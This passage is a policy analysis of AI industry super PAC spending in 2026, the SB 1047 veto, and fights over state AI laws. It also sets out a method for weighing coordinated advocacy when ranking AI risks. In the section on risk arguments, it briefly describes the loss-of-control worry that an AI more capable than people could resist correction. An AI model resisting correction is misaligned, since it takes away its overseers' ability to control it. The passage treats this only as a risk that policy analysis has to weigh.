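Jacob Coxon's September 2026 thread about leaving Anthropic got 173 million views and probably drew more attention to AI risk than any paid campaign. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, which suggested that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. That year included most of what the two networks spent on primaries.

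The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because their ads usually left out AI. It shows that their spending had not made AI as prominent as Coxon did, but an ad campaign about extinction might have done better. Johnston also reports the polling without figures, so we can't tell whether salience rose a lot that week or had risen very little before.

Either network could have afforded to reach as many people with ads. At $10 per thousand views, 173 million views would cost $1.73 million, less than the networks spent on some individual candidates. But ads would have been less credible than Coxon, who had worked at the company and given up a job there. Journalists also had a reason to cover the resignation, and Johnston describes weeks of serious reporting on AI risk afterwards. Many lawmakers called for regulation, and Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed finding ways to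 pace the development of the most advanced AI.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July, but Johnston dates the surge in attention to September. One person who resigns and tells a frightening story is easier to report on than a thousand signatures. Amodei's essay on pacing AI appeared around the same time as Coxon's thread, so the thread may not have caused the whole surge.

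People can also pay attention to an argument without agreeing with it. Someone could read Coxon's thread, think seriously about extinction for the first time and decide that Coxon was wrong. President Trump responded to the wave of concern by calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. If Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are a good guide, the focus on extinction didn't have to draw attention away from other AI risks either.

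### The 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that favour safeguards or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million. The industry's critics therefore did more of the direct spending on these races, even though Leading the Future had raised more money than any one of them.

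The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to support Alex Bores and that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote, had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

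Democrats won control of Congress in November. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Press reports put its spending on her at $4.8 million, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

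Gage names these results outside the safest seats:

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans | All lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed one Democrat, Jared Moskowitz of Florida | Won |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans | Four lost; Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which want to make AI money toxic | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All lost |

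The last row is usually reported as 11 wins out of 11, but that total counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him.

Party explains these results better than AI does. Leading the Future and Public First backed 13 of the candidates in the table, and 12 of them fit the pattern of Democrats winning and Republicans losing. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, backed by Leading the Future, won.

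Voters' views on data centres are clearer, because they could vote on them directly. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those measures were about buildings and local resources, so the results are little evidence of what voters think about misuse or loss of control.

### Why win rates mislead

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. The group could have achieved that record by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

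White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups copied. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. In White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The overall win rate is

win rate = (safe wins + competitive wins) / all races = (74 + 10) / 92 = 91%

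If Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race was a coin toss, Fairshake would still have expected to win the 74 uncompetitive races and 9 of the 18 competitive ones. That total of 83 out of 92, or 90 percent, is one fewer than it actually won.

Counting dollars instead of races would avoid this problem, and about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went toward supporting candidates who lost. But this measure can make a group look less effective than it is, because the group may spend most where its candidate is already in trouble. A fair test would compare the result with what independent forecasters expected before the group got involved.

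Stan reports that Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its wins in those seats aren't evidence that it can change who gets elected, though the spending might still buy some goodwill from the winners.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

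Opponents made several claims that didn't match the bill:

- *Developers could go to prison if someone misused their model.* Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, both raised the threat of prison. An early version did require some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means deliberately lying, so an honest mistake wouldn't have counted. Lawmakers removed the provision in August.
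- *The bill would crush small start-ups.* Few start-ups spend $100 million to train a model. A company that adapted someone else's model would have taken on the main duties only if it spent at least $10 million doing so.
- *AI companies would leave California.* The bill applied to developers that did business in the state, so moving their offices wouldn't have helped.

Critics had a better argument about open models. A developer can't control what people do with a model after they download it, so the threat of a lawsuit might have led some companies to stop releasing their best models. That could have hurt start-ups and university researchers who rely on those models, even though the bill didn't cover them.

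Polls found very different levels of public support for SB 1047, which most people had probably never heard of until a pollster described it to them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59 and 70 percent of Californians in favour in three surveys. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent. Its question included a warning that start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats".

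Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Earlier that month he had said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, so he had heard the industry's better argument. In his veto message, he objected instead that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. That is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the bill would crush start-ups. The claim about prison may have had little to do with the veto, though Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones.

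One year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and its liability for catastrophes. The opponents of SB 1047 therefore got a delay and a weaker law, mostly through open lobbying. Wiener won a seat in Congress in 2026 with Public First's support.

### The fight over state laws

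The industry's allies came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025, when few people were paying attention to the issue. In May, the House passed a budget bill by a single vote. The bill was more than 1,000 pages long and included a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

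Senator Ted Cruz pushed a Senate version of the ban that used federal broadband money to pressure the states. By then, attorneys general and governors from both parties had objected, along with child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Leading the Future launched the following month.

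Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. The Texas Tribune reported that in March 2026 the White House sent congressional leaders a framework that urged them to override state laws that "impose undue burdens".

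Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have become less favourable to the industry since 2025. The ten-year ban included nothing for the public in exchange, while the House draft and the Senate talks of 2026 paired the limits with federal duties for AI companies.

Public First spent money to protect state laws, but so many governors, parents' groups and voters objected that Congress might have changed course without that spending. The 99 to 1 vote came before either network had spent anything on an election.

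### Whose evidence reaches officials

Researchers can look for signs of industry influence in the public record of what senators and witnesses say at hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts ten industry representatives among the witnesses, but the paper gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so the industry's share was either 63 or 48 percent.

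Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies need freedom to beat foreign rivals. Sometimes the senators dropped the witnesses' qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't do this. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development.

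But the hearings don't always show who influenced whom. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker and an Nvidia executive both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Some of the grandest claims also came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about losing control of AI, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion. Senators may simply have believed what many educated people believed in 2023.

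Federal agencies hear from a wider group, because anyone can comment when an agency asks for views on a possible rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI. Compared with business comments of the same length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

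Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, with an emphasis on legal sources. Companies may therefore leave detailed arguments to their associations. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses' sparse citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This criticism is partly fair, but a company describing its own products may have useful knowledge that it can't cite.

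The study measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Other research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have influenced final rules more than other commenters have. Tran and colleagues also excluded mass campaigns and more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, so the sample provides little evidence about how ordinary people took part. Together, the two studies suggest that the industry's advantage comes more from invitations and access than from the amount of evidence it supplies.

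### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offered an explanation for this kind of advantage in his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely take an interest in the rules. Politicians therefore had little to gain from studying the subject and usually deferred to the managers who understood it. Managers got their way through lobbying and expertise much more than through campaign donations.

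Culpepper argued that this advantage shrinks when the public pays attention. Politicians then have a reason to learn about the issue, and they may lose votes if they side with business. By the time a company has to buy television ads, its lobbying out of public view has often already failed.

The fight over banning state AI laws fits this theory well. The ban passed the House while some members who voted for it didn't know about it, then lost almost unanimously once people noticed. The industry's largest super PAC appeared only after that defeat. SB 1047 is harder to explain because it got national news coverage and the industry still won. But most Californians weren't following it, so Newsom could veto it without much fear of angering voters.

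An important difference between AI and takeover rules is that the AI industry's own spending helped draw public attention to the subject. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters while trying to influence the debate. Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. He has an obvious reason to look for something positive in his loss, but two networks spending more than $20 million on one House primary was almost certain to make reporters ask why.

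Spending and public attention rose together, so the timing alone can't show which caused the other. Each probably increased the other, and events such as Coxon's resignation probably drew far more attention than either network did.

Quiet politics can also continue within a subject that gets a lot of public attention. Millions of people now have an opinion about data centres, but very few know how a Senate draft defines a "large developer" or who could sue one. Companies probably still have the most influence over details like these. For example, Bores championed a New York law that Governor Hochul softened before signing, despite public attention.

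### Did the campaigns backfire or frighten politicians?

Many commentators think the industry hurt itself by spending on politics. The magazine In These Times ran an article titled *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some opponents made the money a campaign issue. In North Carolina, one ad attacked Laurie Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost.

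A survey by Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns against AI money, seems to support this view. Three quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*. But super PACs can't legally donate to federal candidates, so the question described something that doesn't happen. Most voters also never find out who paid for an ad, and people often overestimate how much one fact would change their vote.

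The opposing view is that campaign spending works by frightening politicians, an effect that neither polls nor election results would show. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them". Suppose 50 state legislators are each thinking about sponsoring a strict AI bill. Spending $8 million against every one of them would cost $400 million. But if a campaign spends $8 million against one and 20 of the others quietly drop their bills, it has succeeded, even if the ads changed no voter's mind and the first target lost for other reasons.

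Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, doubts that the groups are trying to change anyone's position. He told the Tribune that their strategy is "to elect kindred spirits". If so, the groups' poor results in competitive races mean they achieved little in the next Congress beyond helping some candidates through primaries in safe seats.

Many politicians were not afraid of the technology industry in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. It cites estimates that the 2026 ads cost $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, and many of the ads were mainly about the cost of living or Trump's rich donors. But candidates who were terrified of the industry would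 not have paid to attack it on television.

But an ad commits a candidate to very little. A senator who denounced technology billionaires in October could agree in March to drop a liability clause that hardly any voters have heard of. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, but it has promised that "2028 will show who actually cares" and still has more than $20 million.

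The evidence for a backlash among voters is better than the evidence for fear among politicians, mainly because voters answer polls, while politicians rarely admit to being afraid. Researchers could look for signs of that fear in the bills state legislators sponsor. If the attack on Bores worked as a warning, legislators who hope to run for Congress should have sponsored fewer strict AI bills after June 2026 than before, while those who planned to retire should have sponsored about as many.

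## How to rank risk arguments when attention may have been steered

Suppose a legislative aide has time to work on one AI bill this year. Five groups have written to warn about the same risk, and nobody has written about any other. The letters would look the same whether the groups reached their view separately or one organiser asked them all to write, but they are much stronger evidence if the groups are independent.

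### Counting linked endorsements

Say the aide starts out thinking that the odds of the warning being true are 1 to 10. If each independent endorsement triples the odds, then n of them give

new odds = (1 / 10) × 3^n

If the odds start at 1 to 10 and each independent endorsement triples them, five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 243, to about 24 to 1. Five endorsements from one campaign count as one, so they raise the odds only to 3 to 10.

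| Who endorsed the warning | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Five independent groups | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Five groups in one campaign | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| Five groups in one campaign, four of which check the claim a little before signing | 6 to 10 | 38% |
| Five groups paid by a sponsor that would back the claim even if it were false | 1 to 10 | 9% |

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares linked endorsements to the opinions of a guru's followers. If they believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this example isn't true in general. A follower might refuse to repeat an absurd claim, for instance, so their agreement would carry some information. The calculation behind the 38 percent in the table allows for this by multiplying the odds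 by 1.2 for each of the four groups that check the claim.

The aide usually won't know whether the groups are linked, and even a small chance that they are makes a big difference. Suppose an independent group endorses 60 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones, and there is a 10 percent chance that the five groups act as one. The chance that all five endorse the warning is then

if it is true: 0.9 × 0.6^5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.130

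if it is false: 0.9 × 0.2^5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020

Five matching letters are about 6.4 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, so the probability that it is true rises to only 39 percent, compared with 96 percent if the groups were certainly independent. Five independent groups would all endorse a false warning about once in 3,000 cases, while five linked groups would do so in one case in five. A sixth letter from the same circle would slightly lower the odds that the warning is true, because it would make coordination a better explanation for the agreement. A letter from a group that could not be tied to the others would triple those odds. A journalist who has five matching quotes should therefore look for a sixth from someone who usually disagrees with those five people or their funders.

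People don't naturally make this adjustment. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read four different experts were 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than the third group, and people who read one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident.

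Participants generally remembered which experts the articles had cited, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The result held when the researchers replaced the articles with essays by students who couldn't have checked the claims. People even made the mistake right after saying that separate sources are more believable. But *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, which used a mock social media feed, found that people did give independent sources more weight once they had seen many claims.

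### What a sponsor's motive can show

If the aide finds out that an AI company paid for all five letters, that alone doesn't show that the warning is false. Concluding that it does would be the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a book on bad arguments, describes as arguing for a conclusion based solely on a claim's origin. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* discusses the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream was a poor reason to believe benzene had that structure, but chemists soon had better reasons.

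Someone's motive matters when people have to take their word for something. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* explains that a defence lawyer can fairly question a witness's honesty, because the jury needs to know whether to believe the witness.

Most arguments about AI policy include some claims that must be taken on someone's word. Suppose a company says that a testing rule would delay its next model by a year, which would let China take the lead. Anyone can assess whether a year is long enough for China to do so, but only the company knows how long the tests would take, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A policy aide should discount the one-year figure, ask an outside engineer for an estimate, and then judge the rest of the argument without regard to who made it.

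A motive is also a reason to ask what the sponsor left out, such as tests with less reassuring results.

### A procedure for ranking risks

An aide, a researcher or a campaign group can reduce the effect of steered attention by working in this order:

1. Write down the strongest version of each argument, in words that its defenders would accept.
2. Score each risk for likelihood, severity and tractability (how much of the harm a realistic effort could prevent). Finish before looking at polls, headlines or letters.
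3. Compare the ranking with how much attention the media and officials give each risk.
4. Investigate the biggest gaps, and change a score only if the investigation turns up evidence about the risk itself.

The scores combine by multiplication:

harm prevented = likelihood × severity × share of the harm that the effort prevents

Suppose one risk has a 10 percent chance of doing $500 billion of damage and another has a 50 percent chance of doing $50 billion. The first is twice as bad on average ($50 billion against $25 billion). But if the available policies would prevent 2 percent of the first harm and 20 percent of the second, working on the second prevents five times as much damage.

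The order of the steps matters because attention can affect even experts' rankings. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th when experts scored the severity of risks in their own fields, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been influenced by how prominent a risk was outside their own field, though they may also have cared about something the severity scale missed.

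How much attention a risk gets is still useful to know once the scores are written down. A researcher may achieve more on a risk that few others are studying, while an official may be able to pass a bill only when voters care about it.

### Misuse, loss of control and jobs

The strongest versions of three of the main AI risk arguments are roughly these:

- *Misuse.* AI could give many people abilities that only specialists have now, and a single person could use them to cause a disaster.
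- *Loss of control.* Developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend, and a system more capable than people could resist correction.
- *Jobs.* AI could replace workers faster than they can find other work, while most of the gains go to the people who own it.

Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

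Political attention can be estimated from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which counts the risks mentioned in 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) does something similar for news articles from 2022 to 2024 about AI's harms, but uses broader categories.

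| | Misuse (weapons and cyberattacks) | Loss of control (AI pursuing its own goals) | Jobs (inequality and unemployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as usual | 21% | About 17% | Over 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe, with precautions | 12% | 9% | 11% |
| Federal documents that mention it | 112 (16%) | 38 (6%) | 36 (5%) |
| Documents with detailed measures | 48 | 10 | 7 |
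| US news articles on the broader category | 31% | 20% | 37% |

Misuse scores highest, but the three scores are close, and the scale leaves out the most important difference. It puts human extinction in the same category as a loss of $100 billion, about 0.3 percent of annual US economic output. Suppose one in a thousand loss-of-control catastrophes killed everyone. Those cases alone would account for about 1.4 million expected deaths (17 percent × 0.001 × 8.2 billion people). A 21 percent chance of a misuse disaster that killed a million people would account for 210,000. A misuse disaster could also be far worse than that, so the example doesn't settle the order, but it shows why anyone ranking these risks has to estimate the worst cases separately.

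The percentages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher chances of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though at least one counted only disasters that killed 800 million people.

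The survey included no question about tractability. When experts assumed precautions, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by a little over 40 percent for misuse and nearly half for loss of control, which could mean both risks are fairly tractable. But higher estimates had more room to fall, and experts may have imagined different precautions.

#### What explains the gaps?

Federal documents mention misuse three times as often as loss of control, although the experts scored the two similarly. Hidden campaigns are unlikely to explain much of this, because the documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and Leading the Future launched only in August 2025. Ordinary lobbying could have contributed, and so could the agencies and laws that governments already have for weapons and computer crime. Hung and colleagues found that risks that fit existing categories of regulation were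 more likely to get detailed rules. Labeling may also explain some of the gap, because another 123 documents mention "dangerous capabilities", a category that overlaps with loss of control.

Jobs show the opposite pattern, since they belong to the broad category that got the most US news coverage but few federal AI documents mention them. That category also includes the environment and the concentration of power, so only part of the 37 percent is about jobs. Hung and colleagues excluded general laws, such as those on unemployment insurance, which may protect workers without mentioning AI. To find out whether companies kept jobs off the agenda, a researcher could look for job protections that lawmakers removed from draft bills and ask who requested the change.

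The same approach works for research. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on harm to users' thinking or mental health, a subject that gets plenty of public discussion. They suspect that companies have little reason to discourage heavy use and that academics follow the industry's lead. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that gradual harm is harder to measure than an offensive answer. They acknowledge that these explanations rest largely on their own perceptions. Given the low severity score that experts gave overreliance, researchers may be partly right to work on other things, though 10 papers still seems very few.

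### Should advocates use weak arguments?

An advocate who has ranked the risks still has to decide how to talk about them. The best argument for a safety law may be technical and dull and draw less attention than a weaker one.

The case for using the shakier argument is that a law won't get enough votes unless people care about it. Many people won't examine an argument closely, so a vivid claim may win more of them over than a careful one. The other side may be exaggerating too. If the risk is real and the vote is this month, an advocate who insists on perfect arguments could lose, and people could be harmed.

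The argument against using a figure that a company can easily refute is that the refutation may make the company look like the expert. Goldman argues that listeners who can't judge the evidence themselves can reasonably treat a speaker as more expert if that speaker keeps answering objections and the opponent can't. Listeners who see the figure refuted may also distrust the advocate's sound claims.

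How these costs compare depends on how many people hear the reply. Suppose a sound argument wins 100 lasting supporters and a flawed one wins 250, all of whom leave if they hear it refuted. The flawed argument does better only if fewer than 60 percent of them hear the refutation. If everyone who leaves becomes an opponent and cancels out a remaining supporter, the limit falls to 30 percent:

250 × (1 − r) − 250 × r = 100, so r = 0.3

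where r is the share who hear the refutation. A company with a large advertising budget can probably reach more than 30 percent of the people it cares about. The flawed argument is therefore most tempting just before a vote, when there is little time for a reply, and most costly for a group that expects to be campaigning for years.

Someone who spreads a claim they know is wrong is also deceiving their own supporters, even if the law they want is good.

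Advocates can avoid much of the dilemma because a popular argument can also be a strong one. Residents who worry about a data centre's water use can ask how much it will take from the local supply, and leave out the claim that every chatbot answer uses a bottle of water. Someone whose main fear is extinction can also campaign honestly about jobs if they think the jobs argument is sound. But supporters who join over jobs may want retraining and better unemployment benefits, and may lose interest when the group asks for limits on advanced models. Telling them early what else the group wants would put some of them off but prevent a worse surprise later.

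A group that drops every claim it can't defend will sometimes lose a vote it could have won. Such a loss is usually worth accepting, because arguments about AI will continue for years and the group will need people to believe it next time.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Readers who know about hidden campaigns can make the opposite mistake and treat sincere people as plants. In the example of the five letters, wrongly treating the independent groups as one campaign would lower the odds from 24:1 to 3:10. That error is as large as mistaking one campaign for five independent groups, and it could lead an official to ignore a real danger.

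Accusations about where an idea came from are also unusually persuasive. *The Genetic Fallacy* says they "have a force among humans that they would not have among ideal Bayesians", who would weigh all the evidence correctly. A company can use such accusations against its critics, and critics can use them to avoid admitting their own side's mistakes. If campaigners had blamed the industry for the exaggerated water figures, they might never have corrected them.

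A reader can doubt that five letters are independent without believing that their writers were paid. On the figures used for the aide's five letters, their agreement raises the chance of coordination from 10 percent to about 78 percent. Coordination is then likely, but an accusation of it would still be false more than one time in five, and groups can coordinate without anyone paying them. The sensible response is to give the matching letters little weight and answer their argument, without accusing anyone based only on the match.

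### Labels, donor lists and expert panels

With better disclosure, people would have to guess less. Political organisations contacted more than a quarter of US influencers during the 2024 election cycle, according to Tech Policy Press, but federal rules generally don't require influencers to disclose when they are paid. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) describes a draft rule that required a label if a sponsor paid a platform to promote an influencer's post, but not if the sponsor paid only the influencer.

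In October 2025, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to require "paid for by" labels on influencers' political ads (*CLC Petitions FEC to Require Disclaimers on Influencers' Paid Political Ads*, 2025). Representative Mark Takano then proposed the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff planned a Senate version, according to Tani's *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (2026).

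By August 2026, only California and Texas required paid creators to disclose campaign money (Austin, *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, 2026). Enforcement has been light. California's regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, then closed the case without fines (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, 2026). In September, the celebrity news site RadarOnline reported a new California law with criminal penalties (Schilling, *California Influencers Could Face Criminal Penalties Under New Law*, 2026). One creator quoted by Fortune (2026) supported transparency but worried that such a law could be unfair to people just trying to make a living. Fining the sponsor instead of the creator would meet that objection.

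Takano's bill covers posts that a political committee pays for. Build American AI is a nonprofit, and its influencers talked about Chinese AI without asking anyone to vote for a candidate, so the bill would probably not have covered their posts. A label rule would need to cover ads about issues as well as candidates to reach such campaigns.

| Remedy | What it could reveal in the AI cases | What it would miss |
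|---|---|---|
| Labels on paid posts | Who paid for the videos about Chinese AI, if the rule covers ads about issues | Fake accounts such as "John Doomer" |
| Donor disclosure | Who funds Build American AI and Public First Action | Which contractors did the work, and on whose orders |
| Structured expert surveys | Which risks rank higher or lower than their coverage suggests | Who is behind a campaign, and mistakes that most experts share |

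Campaign Legal Center wants stronger donor disclosure and an end to unlimited political spending by companies and billionaires. Disclosure would affect both AI networks, since each includes a group that can keep its donors secret. The main drawback is that people who give to unpopular causes could face harassment, though limiting the rule to large donations would protect most of them. Few voters look up donors, so disclosure mainly helps journalists, rival campaigns and officials. Labels would do more for people scrolling through videos, because they appear while viewers are deciding whom to believe.

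A structured expert survey gives officials a ranking that depends less on who has been writing to them. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. Experts can still have a stake in the answer, and nine of the participants worked for leading AI companies. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the results, and they published the data for others to check.

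The 272 experts' answers also aren't fully independent, because many of the experts have read the same papers, and after the first round they had all seen each other's answers. An official who wants to know how many of them reached a view separately should look at the first round. The next survey should also ask which precautions would work and what they would cost, because an official choosing between two bills needs to know how much harm each would prevent.
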